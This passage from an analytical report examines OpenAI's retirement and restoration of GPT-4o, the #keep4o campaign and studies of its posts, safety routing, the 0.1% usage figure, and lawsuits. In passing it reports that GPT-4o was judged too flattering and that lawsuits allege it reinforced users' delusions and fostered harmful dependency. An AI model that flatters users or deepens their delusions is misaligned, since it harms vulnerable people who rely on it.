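On the 12th, Altman added a second promise that if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, it would give "plenty of notice", but he did not say how much. Turley told Heath that he wanted to give people a "heads up" on when and how a retirement would happen, as OpenAI already did for developers and Enterprise customers. He said he would love to keep the model if there was no major reason to retire it, but he would not commit to a period. Neither executive offered Plus users permanent access, though Dana had taken Altman's first promise to mean that, and others may have done the same.

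Advance notice of a model's retirement helps some users more than others. Users who have built a routine around a model can use the time to test a replacement and rewrite their prompts. Platformer argued that people deserve at least several months for this. For users attached to the model, a warning mainly removes the shock. Anthropic had given about two months' notice before it shut off three of its Claude 3 models that summer, and around 200 people still held a funeral for them in a San Francisco warehouse on 2 August.

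### What Altman and Turley said they had learned

Turley discussed the launch at length in an interview with Heath, published as *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*. He said that not continuing to offer GPT-4o, at least for a while, was "a miss". OpenAI had expected demanding users to want the old models, so it kept them on the Pro plan, but it had not realized how many such users were on its other plans.

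Turley was also surprised that people could feel so strongly about one model's personality, as opposed to ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI had introduced four optional personalities on launch day, including a "warm and laid-back" one called Listener, and he had thought GPT-5 already dealt with much of the criticism of GPT-4o's manner. He now wanted to find out whether people loved GPT-4o itself or particular traits that another model could have.

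Turley was less comfortable with users who described GPT-4o as their only friend. He said he had not wanted to build this into ChatGPT, and he saw it as a side effect that OpenAI needed to take seriously and study.

On Thursday 14 August, Altman, Turley and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco. Roytburg reported that Altman admitted the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" and said it had learned a lesson about changing a product overnight for so many users. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, OpenAI had assumed that nearly everyone would be happy with a better model and had not considered the parasocial relationships, or one-sided emotional bonds, that some users had formed with GPT-4o and other models.

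That is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement on X earlier in the week that OpenAI had been "closely tracking" attachment to its models for about a year. The company's research with MIT, published earlier in 2025, had also found that users were sensitive to such changes. Al-Sibai concluded in *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT* that OpenAI did not know its users. The research suggests a narrower failure, in which some people at the company knew that such users existed, but those planning the launch either didn't take the findings into account or thought too few people were affected to matter.

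At the dinner, Altman still thought the number was small. He estimated that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT, but the reporters didn't say how he reached that estimate. Even 0.1% of 700 million users would be 700,000 people. The estimate also excludes people who were attached to a model in ways Altman didn't consider unhealthy, and there could be many of them. Asked whether he had felt any grief over GPT-4o himself, he said he "had not an ounce of that".

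### Why OpenAI changed its mind

Turley said that ChatGPT's usage had risen since the launch, so Heath asked him why OpenAI would bring back GPT-4o, which it had to pay to run. Turley answered that a good product has to serve both average users and the most demanding ones, and that chasing short-term numbers is usually "a way to run a product into the ground". He added that usage data might not show how power users feel, so OpenAI also had to spend time where they gather, in this case largely Reddit.

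OpenAI may have brought GPT-4o back because customers were cancelling their subscriptions. Ticong (2025) linked the two in the title *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Some customers certainly threatened to leave, and a Reddit post accusing OpenAI of a bait-and-switch, whose writer was "done", got 10,000 upvotes. But upvotes don't show how many people cancelled, and Turley gave no figure when Heath asked whether the backlash had hurt ChatGPT. He said usage was rising, but total usage can grow while some Plus subscribers leave. Altman's remark at the dinner that API revenue had roughly doubled in 48 hours doesn't rule out cancellations either, because that money came from developers. Restoring the model only for paying customers would fit a worry about losing them, but it would fit equally well if OpenAI had too few chips to offer GPT-4o to everyone.

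There is better evidence that public pressure set off the reversal. Altman made the promise about a day after the launch, during a public question session that users had filled with demands for GPT-4o. He also had to explain the broken switcher and a chart in the launch presentation that gave a lower score a much taller bar. Platformer called the episode the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history and saw the dinner as damage control. The timing doesn't show whether Altman mainly wanted to end the embarrassment or found the complaints persuasive, and both could easily be true.

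OpenAI acknowledged broken workflows more directly than users' other reasons for wanting GPT-4o back. In his post on attachment, Altman wrote that suddenly removing models that "users depended on in their workflows was a mistake". In January 2026, OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o after some Plus and Pro users told it they needed more time to move work such as creative ideation, and that they preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. Pro users had not lost GPT-4o at launch, so they may have been objecting to the 60-day limit.

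The January explanation shows that one reason OpenAI restored GPT-4o was that users liked its warmth. In their interviews the week after the launch, neither Altman nor Turley said that OpenAI restored it out of concern for people hurt by its loss, and they discussed emotional reliance mostly as a risk to manage. OpenAI's decision about free users also makes that motive less likely. Some of them were presumably as attached to GPT-4o as any subscriber, yet OpenAI did not give them even a few weeks to say goodbye.

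## Who campaigned, and what did they ask for?

#Keep4o had no membership list, so researchers have studied it mainly through what people posted in public. In the first days, far more of those posts were about attachment to GPT-4o than about interrupted work. Over the following months, supporters demanded that OpenAI answer for its conduct about as often as they demanded the model back.

### Attachment and work

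Lai collected the 1,482 public English-language posts that 381 accounts made on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten traits, such as treating GPT-4o as a companion or using it to get more work done. About 27% of the posts expressed what Lai calls relational attachment, and about 13% expressed instrumental dependency. Nearly half of the posts about dependency also expressed attachment. One user, who had named a companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

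These two figures probably understate how far the posts leaned towards attachment. Most of the 13% seems to come from 143 posts whose writers felt valued, confident or understood because of the model. Feeling understood by a chatbot is closer to attachment than to a broken working routine. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were about getting more work done. The 27% must also leave out many posts that treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, because the researchers found that trait in 33% of all posts and Lai's codebook lists it under relationships. OpenAI's leaders emphasized workflows when they explained the reversal, but workflows were a minor theme under this hashtag.

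Still, 59% of the posts showed none of the ten traits. Someone who only demanded the model back, or only attacked OpenAI, would not have counted as attached or dependent.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) sorted 150 posts from 8 and 9 August into six categories. More than 90% came from X, and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 78% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, compared with 38% of the 76 English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of how OpenAI runs its service.

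Naito attributes the gap to culture, because psychologists have found that people in East Asia tend to define themselves more through their relationships than people in the West do. That may be right, but the sample is too small and loosely chosen to test it. Naito defends its size because no new themes about attachment appeared after about 120 posts. That is a sensible check for listing themes, but it doesn't make the percentages reliable. Naito also put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category. Posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese, so this rule probably widened the gap. The second coder was GPT-5, the model criticized in many of the posts. It agreed with Naito on all but 27 posts, and Naito settled those alone.

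Reddit offers a check on the evidence from X, because people can take part in its main ChatGPT forum without using a slogan. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the forum, written between December 2022 and November 2025. A program grouped the posts into recurring topics without a preset list, and the language model GPT-4.1 mini then labelled each post with the topics it contained.

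In the week after GPT-5 was launched, people wrote 4,898 posts on the forum, about 700 a day compared with the usual 125. Three of the four most common labels were complaints:

| Label | Posts | Share of the week's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration or hatred about a product version | 598 | 12.2% |
| Dissatisfaction with GPT-4o's removal and loss of control | 552 | 11.3% |
| Lost, deleted or missing conversations | 370 | 7.6% |
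| At least one of the three | 1,332 | 27.2% |

At least 406 of those 1,332 posts, or 30.5%, also involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT, such as using it for therapy, treating it as a companion or grieving for lost conversations. That is close to Lai's 27% and not far from Naito's 38% for English posts, although each researcher counted something slightly different. Dai and colleagues cite OpenAI's own research, which found that less than 2% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues, and take the contrast as a sign of how much this kind of use matters to people. The contrast could also mean that people who used ChatGPT this way were more likely to post about losing it. Under either explanation, the 30.5% doesn't estimate how many users were attached.

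Companionship and therapy were largely separate uses. Over the three years, Dai and colleagues found 2,926 posts about companionship and 2,253 about therapy, but only 364 about both. Of the posts about companionship alone, 6.6% complained that ChatGPT had recently got worse, compared with 1.0% of those about therapy alone and 3.0% of all posts. People who talked to ChatGPT for company were apparently more sensitive to changes in the model than those who used it for therapy.

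### The right to choose a model

Some users cared as much about how they lost GPT-4o as about the loss itself. Lai quotes one user who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. Another user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who pulls away a child's plate.

Lai suspected that losing the choice of model had turned private grief into a public protest about rights, and used word lists to test this. One list contained phrases about the loss of choice, ranked by strength, with words such as "forced" and "imposed" at the top. Another covered the language of rights, consent and having a say. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, 51.6% also used rights language, compared with about 15% of the other 1,451 posts, including the 41 that mentioned a loss of choice in milder terms. Expressions of grief and friendship were about as common in the coercive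 group (12.9%) as in the posts with little or no language about lost choice (13.6%).

The result suggests that two kinds of complaint coexisted under one hashtag, but it rests on 16 posts, and a handful of busy accounts could have written most of them. The word lists were also inaccurate. When Lai compared them with the researchers' own reading, the list for lost choice had caught no more than about one in six of the relevant posts, and roughly four in ten of the posts flagged by the rights list were not about rights. A simpler explanation is that people who describe a company's decision as forced on them are already using political language, so they are likely to mention rights too. Lai presents the figures as associations and calls the jump among the 31 posts suggestive.

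Very few people using the hashtag discussed moving their companion to another service, although many users of the companion app Soulmate had tried this when it closed. Lai argues that the hashtag's users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so they could only get it back by pressuring OpenAI. Of the 598 replies in Lai's collection, 231 were to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

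### Accountability and access

Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and in every language. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, leaving out replies and reposts. Activity peaked in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Wu wrote instructions defining each category and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-4o, to sort the posts. The model rated 57,419 posts as clear enough to classify.

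About 40% of those posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes, and each could count towards two reasons. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its responses, 29% users' rights, 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement, and 25% wider public or ethical concerns. Only 11% mentioned personalized help or a history of working together, and most of those also mentioned trust or the relationship. As in the first-week posts Lai studied, attachment was a more common reason than work.

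Wu classified demands separately from reasons. Nearly half of the posts, 27,560, made at least one:

| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself, respond to users and take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop interfering with how the model behaves | 21% |
| Let users control which model they use | 20% |
| Stop stigmatizing GPT-4o's users | 13% |
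| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI systems | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model long term, for example through open weights | 4% |
| Compensate users | 1% |

In Wu's count, the Keep4o campaign demanded accountability more often than access, partly because a hashtag could not count as a demand by itself. Someone who criticized OpenAI's silence and added #keep4o was therefore counted only under accountability, even though that person almost certainly wanted the model back too.

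The order of the top two demands is also uncertain. They are 1,135 posts apart, and GPT-4o mini had to distinguish a demand for accountability from general anger at OpenAI, which did not count. Wu has not yet tested how reliably it did this. The only finished test, which is preliminary, covers the reasons. One person and five language models classified the same 200 posts, and the person's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six main reasons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That level of agreement is good enough to trust the broad pattern, but not a gap of four percentage points. The finding that few posts asked for compensation is safer, because a few hundred misclassified posts would not change it.

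The call for accountability came from specific grievances, which felt like insults to people who thought of GPT-4o as a friend. In the presentation that launched GPT-5, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. From September 2025, it also sent some emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user had selected, and many of the demands to stop interfering were about this. In November, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned, meaning that it did not behave as its developers intended, and added, "I hope it dies soon". The employee later deleted the post.

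### The petitions

The campaign's largest petition, *Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT*, opened on Change.org in April 2025, about four months before OpenAI first removed the model, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The petition asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o as an option in both ChatGPT and the API.

The petition drew new attention after OpenAI announced the second retirement in January 2026, and it passed 20,000 signatures. GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) gave the total as 21,900 on the Tuesday after the model left ChatGPT. The total was above 22,000 by 18 February, according to Gizmochina's *Over 22000 sign petition to save GPT-4o as OpenAI retires popular model* (2026), and had reached 23,930 by 11 October. The petition gained only about 2,000 signatures in the almost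 eight months after the retirement.

Some signers' comments appear on Change.org's *4o* page. One signer had feared that a spinal cord injury had damaged their thinking, but was writing again with a GPT-4o persona called Cleo, whom they described as a treasured member of the family. Another had built a memoir project with the model and said they would not have subscribed if GPT-5 had been the first version they used. A third mentioned people who used GPT-4o to build fictional worlds and others who used it as a companion or a sort of therapist. In comments like these, it is hard to separate attachment to the model from its use for work.

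Smaller petitions asked for different things. *Let Users Choose* supported the development of new models and requested GPT-4o only as an optional "legacy" version. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, with 1,196 signatures, argued that people who pay should decide which model they use. *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, with 513 signatures, objected to OpenAI sending GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5. Sel ta's petition, *We demand the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o*, called on Altman to resign and got 551 signatures.

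Some campaigners wanted OpenAI to publish the model's weights so that other people could run it. On 8 August 2025, the day after the first removal, Anna Th (2025) asked in *Save GPT-4o Because Personality Matters* for either a frozen version on subscription or a smaller model to download. 量子位 traces the demand for open weights to a later petition, which opened on 2 February 2026 and had 472 signatures in October. It says campaigners asked for less as their hopes faded: they first asked OpenAI to bring the model back, then to stop substituting another one for it, then to publish it, and finally just not to delete it. The 2025 request for a download doesn't fit that order, but open weights did become more prominent once access through ChatGPT had ended.

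In July 2026 a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights group, asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the Apache 2.0 licence, which would let anyone use and modify it. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI had rated the model low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action in its August 2024 safety report. It asked that, if OpenAI was not ready to decide, the company at least promise publicly not to delete the weights.

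The safety report only partly supports the coalition's argument. It assessed the August 2024 version of the model, but the coalition wants the March 2025 version, which Altman later included among those he found too flattering. The report's three ratings cover misuse by criminals or terrorists, a common objection to publishing a powerful model. None of them covers flattery or emotional reliance, which is the objection that applies most directly to GPT-4o.

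In October 2026, a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba made a more modest proposal. BlueBeba asked for only the finished model, without its training data or OpenAI's methods, and compared this to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe. BlueBeba also argued that OpenAI contradicted itself by treating GPT-4o as obsolete enough to retire but valuable enough to lock away permanently. This is a fair point about commercial secrecy, but a model can be outdated as a product and still reveal things a company wants to keep from competitors.

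### "Addiction" and "delusion"

Three days before the retirement in February, the #keep4o movement set out three demands in its *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026): access to the older models in ChatGPT, published weights for the text-only part of those models, and a signed apology from OpenAI's leaders. They wanted the apology to cover broken promises about the models' future, the rerouting of conversations without consent, and employees' mockery of users. The campaigners said one employee had advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach for the day of the retirement.

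Some campaigners objected strongly to how executives and journalists described them. They regarded GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" that helped neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, deal with a world that often wasn't built for them. They considered it insulting and dangerous to call that support addiction or delusion. Damore's *Open Source GPT-4o* makes the same case from personal experience. She wrote that the model had not "fixed" her but had stayed with her pain without flinching or labelling it, and she felt that users had a claim to what they had created with it.

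The campaigners also argued that OpenAI had sold GPT-4o on its capacity for closeness, and began to treat closeness as a psychiatric problem only when it wanted to withdraw the model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, Altman posted a single word, "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an artificial voice. OpenAI can reasonably answer the charge of bad faith by saying that a company can discover a risk after launch and would be wrong to ignore it. But the history makes it harder for OpenAI to treat attachment as something users brought on themselves.

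The objection to the labels is fair when they are applied to everyone. Being fond of a chatbot is not a delusion, and many of the uses supporters described, such as writing or organizing their thoughts, would seem ordinary with any other tool. Altman thought unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT were rare. But some people came to serious harm during long conversations with it, and someone who has been misled by a chatbot may sincerely report that it helped. Testimony can therefore show that many people valued GPT-4o and why, but not how many of them the model harmed.

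The campaigners tried to settle that with their own survey of 604 people. Three-quarters said that GPT-4o had increased their real-world connections, and only 1% said that their social lives had got worse. In the month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT, by contrast, heavier users ended up lonelier. The researchers in that trial at least measured people at the start and the end. The survey came from a campaign to save the model, so supporters were the people most likely to answer it.

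The #keep4o movement also drew stronger conclusions from the results than they support. It reported that 47% of respondents had therapists who approved of their use of GPT-4o, but described this in one place as a share of all the users surveyed and in another as a share of those who used the model for accessibility. It compared the model's benefits to those of antidepressants using a statistic that measures how closely survey answers varied together. That comparison would have required a similar group of people who did not use GPT-4o.

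The campaigners also cited Lai's work as proof that removing GPT-4o causes a "neurological" form of bereavement, and that people who lose their choice of model are about twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai studied the wording of posts and took no brain measurements. Every post in the collection carried the protest's hashtag, so the data cannot show what makes somebody join. The twofold figure compares how often posts with language about lost choice mentioned rights with how often the other posts did.

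This exaggeration weakened a case that had better evidence, including OpenAI's promise of "plenty of notice", an employee's deleted post and the accounts of disabled users who could explain exactly what the model did for them.

### The people who did not post

These figures don't show how many people wanted GPT-4o back. The percentages from X count posts, and some accounts posted far more than others. Of the 1,482 posts in Lai's dataset, ten accounts wrote 416 (28%), and one of them wrote 79, while 208 of the 381 accounts posted only once. The accounts in Wu's collection averaged almost ten original posts each. In Lai's dataset, 402 posts (27%) expressed attachment, but that doesn't mean 27% of campaigners felt it, let alone 27% of users.

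Selecting posts by hashtag narrows the sample further. Few people type "keep 4o" unless they want to keep the model, and Lai's and Wu's figures leave out anyone who missed it but never used the hashtag or only signed a petition. They also leave out deleted posts and private accounts. Lai adds that people write on social media for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger. This applies especially to a campaign whose supporters knew that OpenAI's executives and the press were reading.

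Dai and colleagues avoided the hashtag problem by collecting posts on every subject, but Reddit's users are more likely to be young, male, white and educated than the general population. People also tend to post about things that are new or provoke strong feelings, so someone who found GPT-5 slightly better, or did not notice the change, had little reason to mention it. The 73% of launch-week posts without one of the three complaint labels are not evidence of satisfaction, because many were about other matters, such as prices.

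The petition comes closer to counting people, but signing takes a few seconds and doesn't show that the signer paid for ChatGPT or had ever chosen GPT-4o. It had 23,930 signatures. Most ChatGPT users never switched from the default model, so it is unfair to the campaigners to compare that number with all 700 million weekly users in August 2025, which gives about one signature for every 29,000 users. OpenAI later said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That would be around 800,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million users, as the campaigners assumed. They disputed the 0.1% figure as misleadingly low, but even 800,000 is more than 30 times the number who signed.

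People who preferred GPT-5 are the hardest to find in this research. They had no hashtag or petition, and none of the four studies was designed to count them. Turley reported that usage rose after the launch, but free users could only use GPT-5, so this doesn't show which model they would have picked.

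## Why did OpenAI retire GPT-4o again, and why did the second campaign fail?

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 because hardly anyone still chose it and newer models now offered what people had liked about it. It did not mention the lawsuits from families who blamed the model for deaths and delusions, although these probably influenced the decision too. The second campaign was louder than the first, but by then the retirement affected only people who had deliberately picked GPT-4o, and OpenAI had had six months to prepare. Many of those users felt they had begun to lose the model the previous autumn.

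### Safety routing

On 2 September 2025, three weeks after GPT-4o returned to the model picker, OpenAI announced a change to the router that chose between its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews new safety features for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the new router would detect when a user was in acute distress and send the message to a reasoning model. Wu notes that OpenAI wrote this could happen "regardless of which model a person first selected", so someone who had picked GPT-4o might get an answer from a different model.

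Later that month, GPT-4o users began to complain about replies that did not sound like GPT-4o. On 27 September, Nick Turley confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. According to his statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, ChatGPT could now switch models whenever a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader trigger than acute distress. It chose the model for each message separately, so a conversation could move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and back. Turley said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but The Decoder reported that it did not otherwise notify them.

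People who used GPT-4o as a confidant had chosen it largely for emotional conversations, which were now the most likely to go to another model. The Decoder described tests by a user called Lex, who found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", as did questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. One person's tests can't show how often this happened across ChatGPT, though other users reported similar results.

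Subscribers could not turn the routing off. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, called the model picker "basically UI theater" and argued that adults should be able to choose a model that suited their own risk tolerance. Others felt that the model OpenAI had restored in August was no longer the one they had chosen. Routing only changed which model answered a given message and did not alter GPT-4o itself. But a chatbot's replies depend on the earlier messages in a conversation, so an answer from GPT-5 could influence what GPT-4o wrote next.

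The complaints continued into November, when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its new GPT-5.1 model. The thread drew more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes, according to The Decoder. Users said they had selected GPT-4o but got answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini" after venting about work or describing a fight in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Some wanted paying customers to be able to turn off the router. Neurodivergent users, who had relied on ChatGPT to organize their thoughts, said it reacted too cautiously to neutral statements. OpenAI answered few of the questions and said it had a lot of feedback to work on.

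The Decoder pointed out that this forum attracts unusually engaged users, while OpenAI designed the router for a broad public that rarely looks at the model menu. That defence is weaker for GPT-4o, since everyone using it in ChatGPT had selected it. Still, a person in crisis might select GPT-4o because it agrees with them, and if that choice overrode the safeguard, they would lose protection when they most needed it. OpenAI could have respected more people's choices by keeping to the narrower trigger it had announced on 2 September.

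### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco one week before the company announced the new router. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of selling a defectively designed product, failing to warn people about it and causing a wrongful death. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's messages were but let the conversation continue, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

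OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the complaint. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that on the day the Raines sued, the company also published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. The timing suggests that the lawsuit at least hastened the September change, although OpenAI may already have been working on the router.

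Seven more lawsuits followed in November. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that ChatGPT fostered a harmful dependency through its memory of intimate details, imitation of human empathy, sycophancy and availability at any hour. Apart from the sycophancy, these were largely the qualities that attached users valued in GPT-4o, and the campaigners disagreed with the plaintiffs mainly about how the model affected people.

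On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 cases so that a single judge could manage them (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported this, but Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, which is suing as executor of Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it. In its *Case Update*, Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the plaintiffs, describes the coordinated cases as arising from GPT-4o.

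Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed her and himself in Connecticut on 5 August 2025, two days before OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, claiming that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and directed them at her, Fortune reported. Soelberg's estate then sued separately in federal court. According to the complaints, he had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o, which reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. A federal judge has declined to halt his estate's case, the Daily Journal reported.

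By 1 December 2026 the number of coordinated lawsuits had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states' complaints cover a wide range of alleged wrongdoing and that many of the claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. Not all the litigation against OpenAI is therefore about GPT-4o.

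In its filings in the coordinated cases, OpenAI defends itself partly by calling ChatGPT a "software based service", not a product. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff can win without proving that the maker was careless, but only if the harm came from a product. The National Law Review expects this argument to be decisive if a court accepts it, though the plaintiffs' negligence claims would presumably be harder to dismiss this way. In the same article, it predicts that AI companies will also invoke Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, but considers this unlikely to work because the plaintiffs' claims target specific design features.

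### Fifteen days' notice

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It had already scheduled the original GPT-5 for removal that day. In August 2025, Altman had promised "plenty of notice" of any retirement, but GPT-4o's users got 15 days.

OpenAI gave developers more warning. On 18 November 2025, it told them, with 91 days' notice, that it would close chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name that pointed to ChatGPT's current version of GPT-4o, on 17 February 2026. A spokesperson stressed then that the date applied only to the API, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had announced no schedule for removing the model from ChatGPT. In January, OpenAI wrote that there were "no changes at this time" in the API, but chatgpt-4o-latest, the closest match there to the model ChatGPT users were losing, still disappeared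 four days after GPT-4o left the app.

OpenAI presented the retirement as the end of a transition. It had brought GPT-4o back in August for people who needed more time, had since used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and now considered the resulting improvements "in place". It acknowledged that losing the model would frustrate some users, and said that retiring older models let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

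Existing conversations remained in users' accounts, but ChatGPT continued them with newer models. Voice mode and image generation did not change, because they ran on models related to GPT-4o but separate from the retired text model. On 11 March, OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT. Anyone who had followed the company's suggestion and moved a creative project or a companion to that model in mid-February had to move it again less than four weeks later.

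### How many people is 0.1%?

OpenAI wrote that "only 0.1% of users" were "still choosing GPT-4o each day". It did not say how many people that was or define "users", and the number depends heavily on the definition.

| If "users" means | Total | 0.1% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users, as Fortune estimated them | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Weekly users in August 2025 | 700 million | 700,000 |
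| Users, as the campaigners assumed | 800 million | 800,000 |

The lowest figure comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Since OpenAI wrote "each day", a daily total is the natural one to use, but 100 million is almost certainly too low. Everybody who uses ChatGPT in a given week uses it on at least one day of that week. The average daily total therefore can't be less than a seventh of the weekly total:

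daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week / 7

ChatGPT would average 100 million daily users only if each of its 700 million weekly users opened it on just one day a week. If they used it on three days a week on average, it would have 300 million daily users, and 0.1% of them would be 300,000.

A daily count may have helped the campaigners, even though it leaves out people who used GPT-4o that week but not that day. Suppose 300,000 people chose GPT-4o on a typical day. If they came back three days a week like everyone else, about 700,000 different people chose it over the week, or 0.1% of weekly users. If they used it every day, the weekly number was still 300,000, or only 0.04% of weekly users. Daily figures give more weight to people with strong habits, and GPT-4o's remaining users probably had them.

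The campaigners' better objection was that OpenAI gave its percentage for "users" without limiting it to subscribers, although only paying customers had been able to select GPT-4o since August. Read literally, the total includes hundreds of millions of people who could not have chosen the model. OpenAI has not confirmed how it calculated the percentage. According to 量子位, the organizers of a petition that opened on 2 February raised this point and added that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5, so they had to change back by hand.

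The published figure of 0.1% probably understated demand for GPT-4o among people who could choose it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. That would still mean 98% of paying customers chose something else on a typical day.

OpenAI's own decisions had also affected how many people used GPT-4o. It had put the model behind a subscription, made another model the default, and diverted some of the conversations for which people valued GPT-4o most. When Altman said in August that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep GPT-4o, he didn't mention that the company would make it harder to use in the meantime. Some people may have stopped choosing GPT-4o because they preferred GPT-5.2, and others because they no longer got GPT-4o when they chose it, but the 0.1% figure doesn't show how many people stopped for each reason.

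### Why the decision held

Wu found that posts with the #keep4o hashtag rose rapidly after the January announcement and peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than in August. On a live podcast on 6 February, the host told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "something now we got to worry about more", but did not address the retirement directly. Users posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions. On 28 February, more than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with hundreds of paper cranes and messages about how the model had helped in their daily lives.

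More posts don't necessarily reach more people. The posts in Wu's eight-month collection had received about 58 million views in total, or roughly 945 each, a small audience compared with the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT every week. In August, people had also been angry about GPT-5's errors, the broken switcher and the loss of other models, and OpenAI needed to rescue the launch of its most important product. In February, most people were already using newer models, so they lost nothing they had chosen.

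The advance notice may have helped OpenAI in the same way. It gave people some time to move their working routines, and critics could no longer accuse the company of removing a model overnight. It did not calm the campaigners, who posted more after the announcement and had two weeks to organize. The notice therefore better explains why the campaign lacked new allies than why it failed to persuade OpenAI.

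Low usage best fits what OpenAI had told users in August, but it explains only why the company had little to gain from keeping GPT-4o. OpenAI must also have had some reason to stop offering the model, since it could have left GPT-4o in a menu that few people opened.

OpenAI may have retired GPT-4o partly to save money. Every extra model needs computing capacity and staff time, and OpenAI had been short of chips in August. In an email to developers about other shutdowns in 2026, quoted in *Deprecation notice* on its forum, OpenAI cited reliability and simpler model selection. It also removed several other models from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, which looks like routine tidying. However, retiring GPT-4o risked losing subscription revenue. At $20 a month, 100,000 subscribers pay $24 million a year and 700,000 pay $168 million, but OpenAI would lose only the revenue from those who left.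 OpenAI has not published what GPT-4o cost to run, so nobody outside the company can tell whether keeping it would have been profitable.

The evidence that OpenAI retired GPT-4o because of liability is circumstantial but fairly strong. OpenAI announced the retirement one day before the court hearing on whether to coordinate the lawsuits. More importantly, Wu notes that OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. By continuing to offer GPT-4o to consumers, OpenAI was offering a model it had described as worse in the respect at issue in court.

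However, OpenAI left GPT-4o in the API, and business customers could use it in custom chatbots until April. A company that considered the model too dangerous for any use would have removed it everywhere. But the coordinated cases are about consumers who talked to ChatGPT, whereas businesses and developers build their own products and can add their own safeguards. OpenAI may have withdrawn the model in this order because it was worried specifically about vulnerable people using the consumer app, but the order is equally consistent with giving paying businesses more time to adapt.

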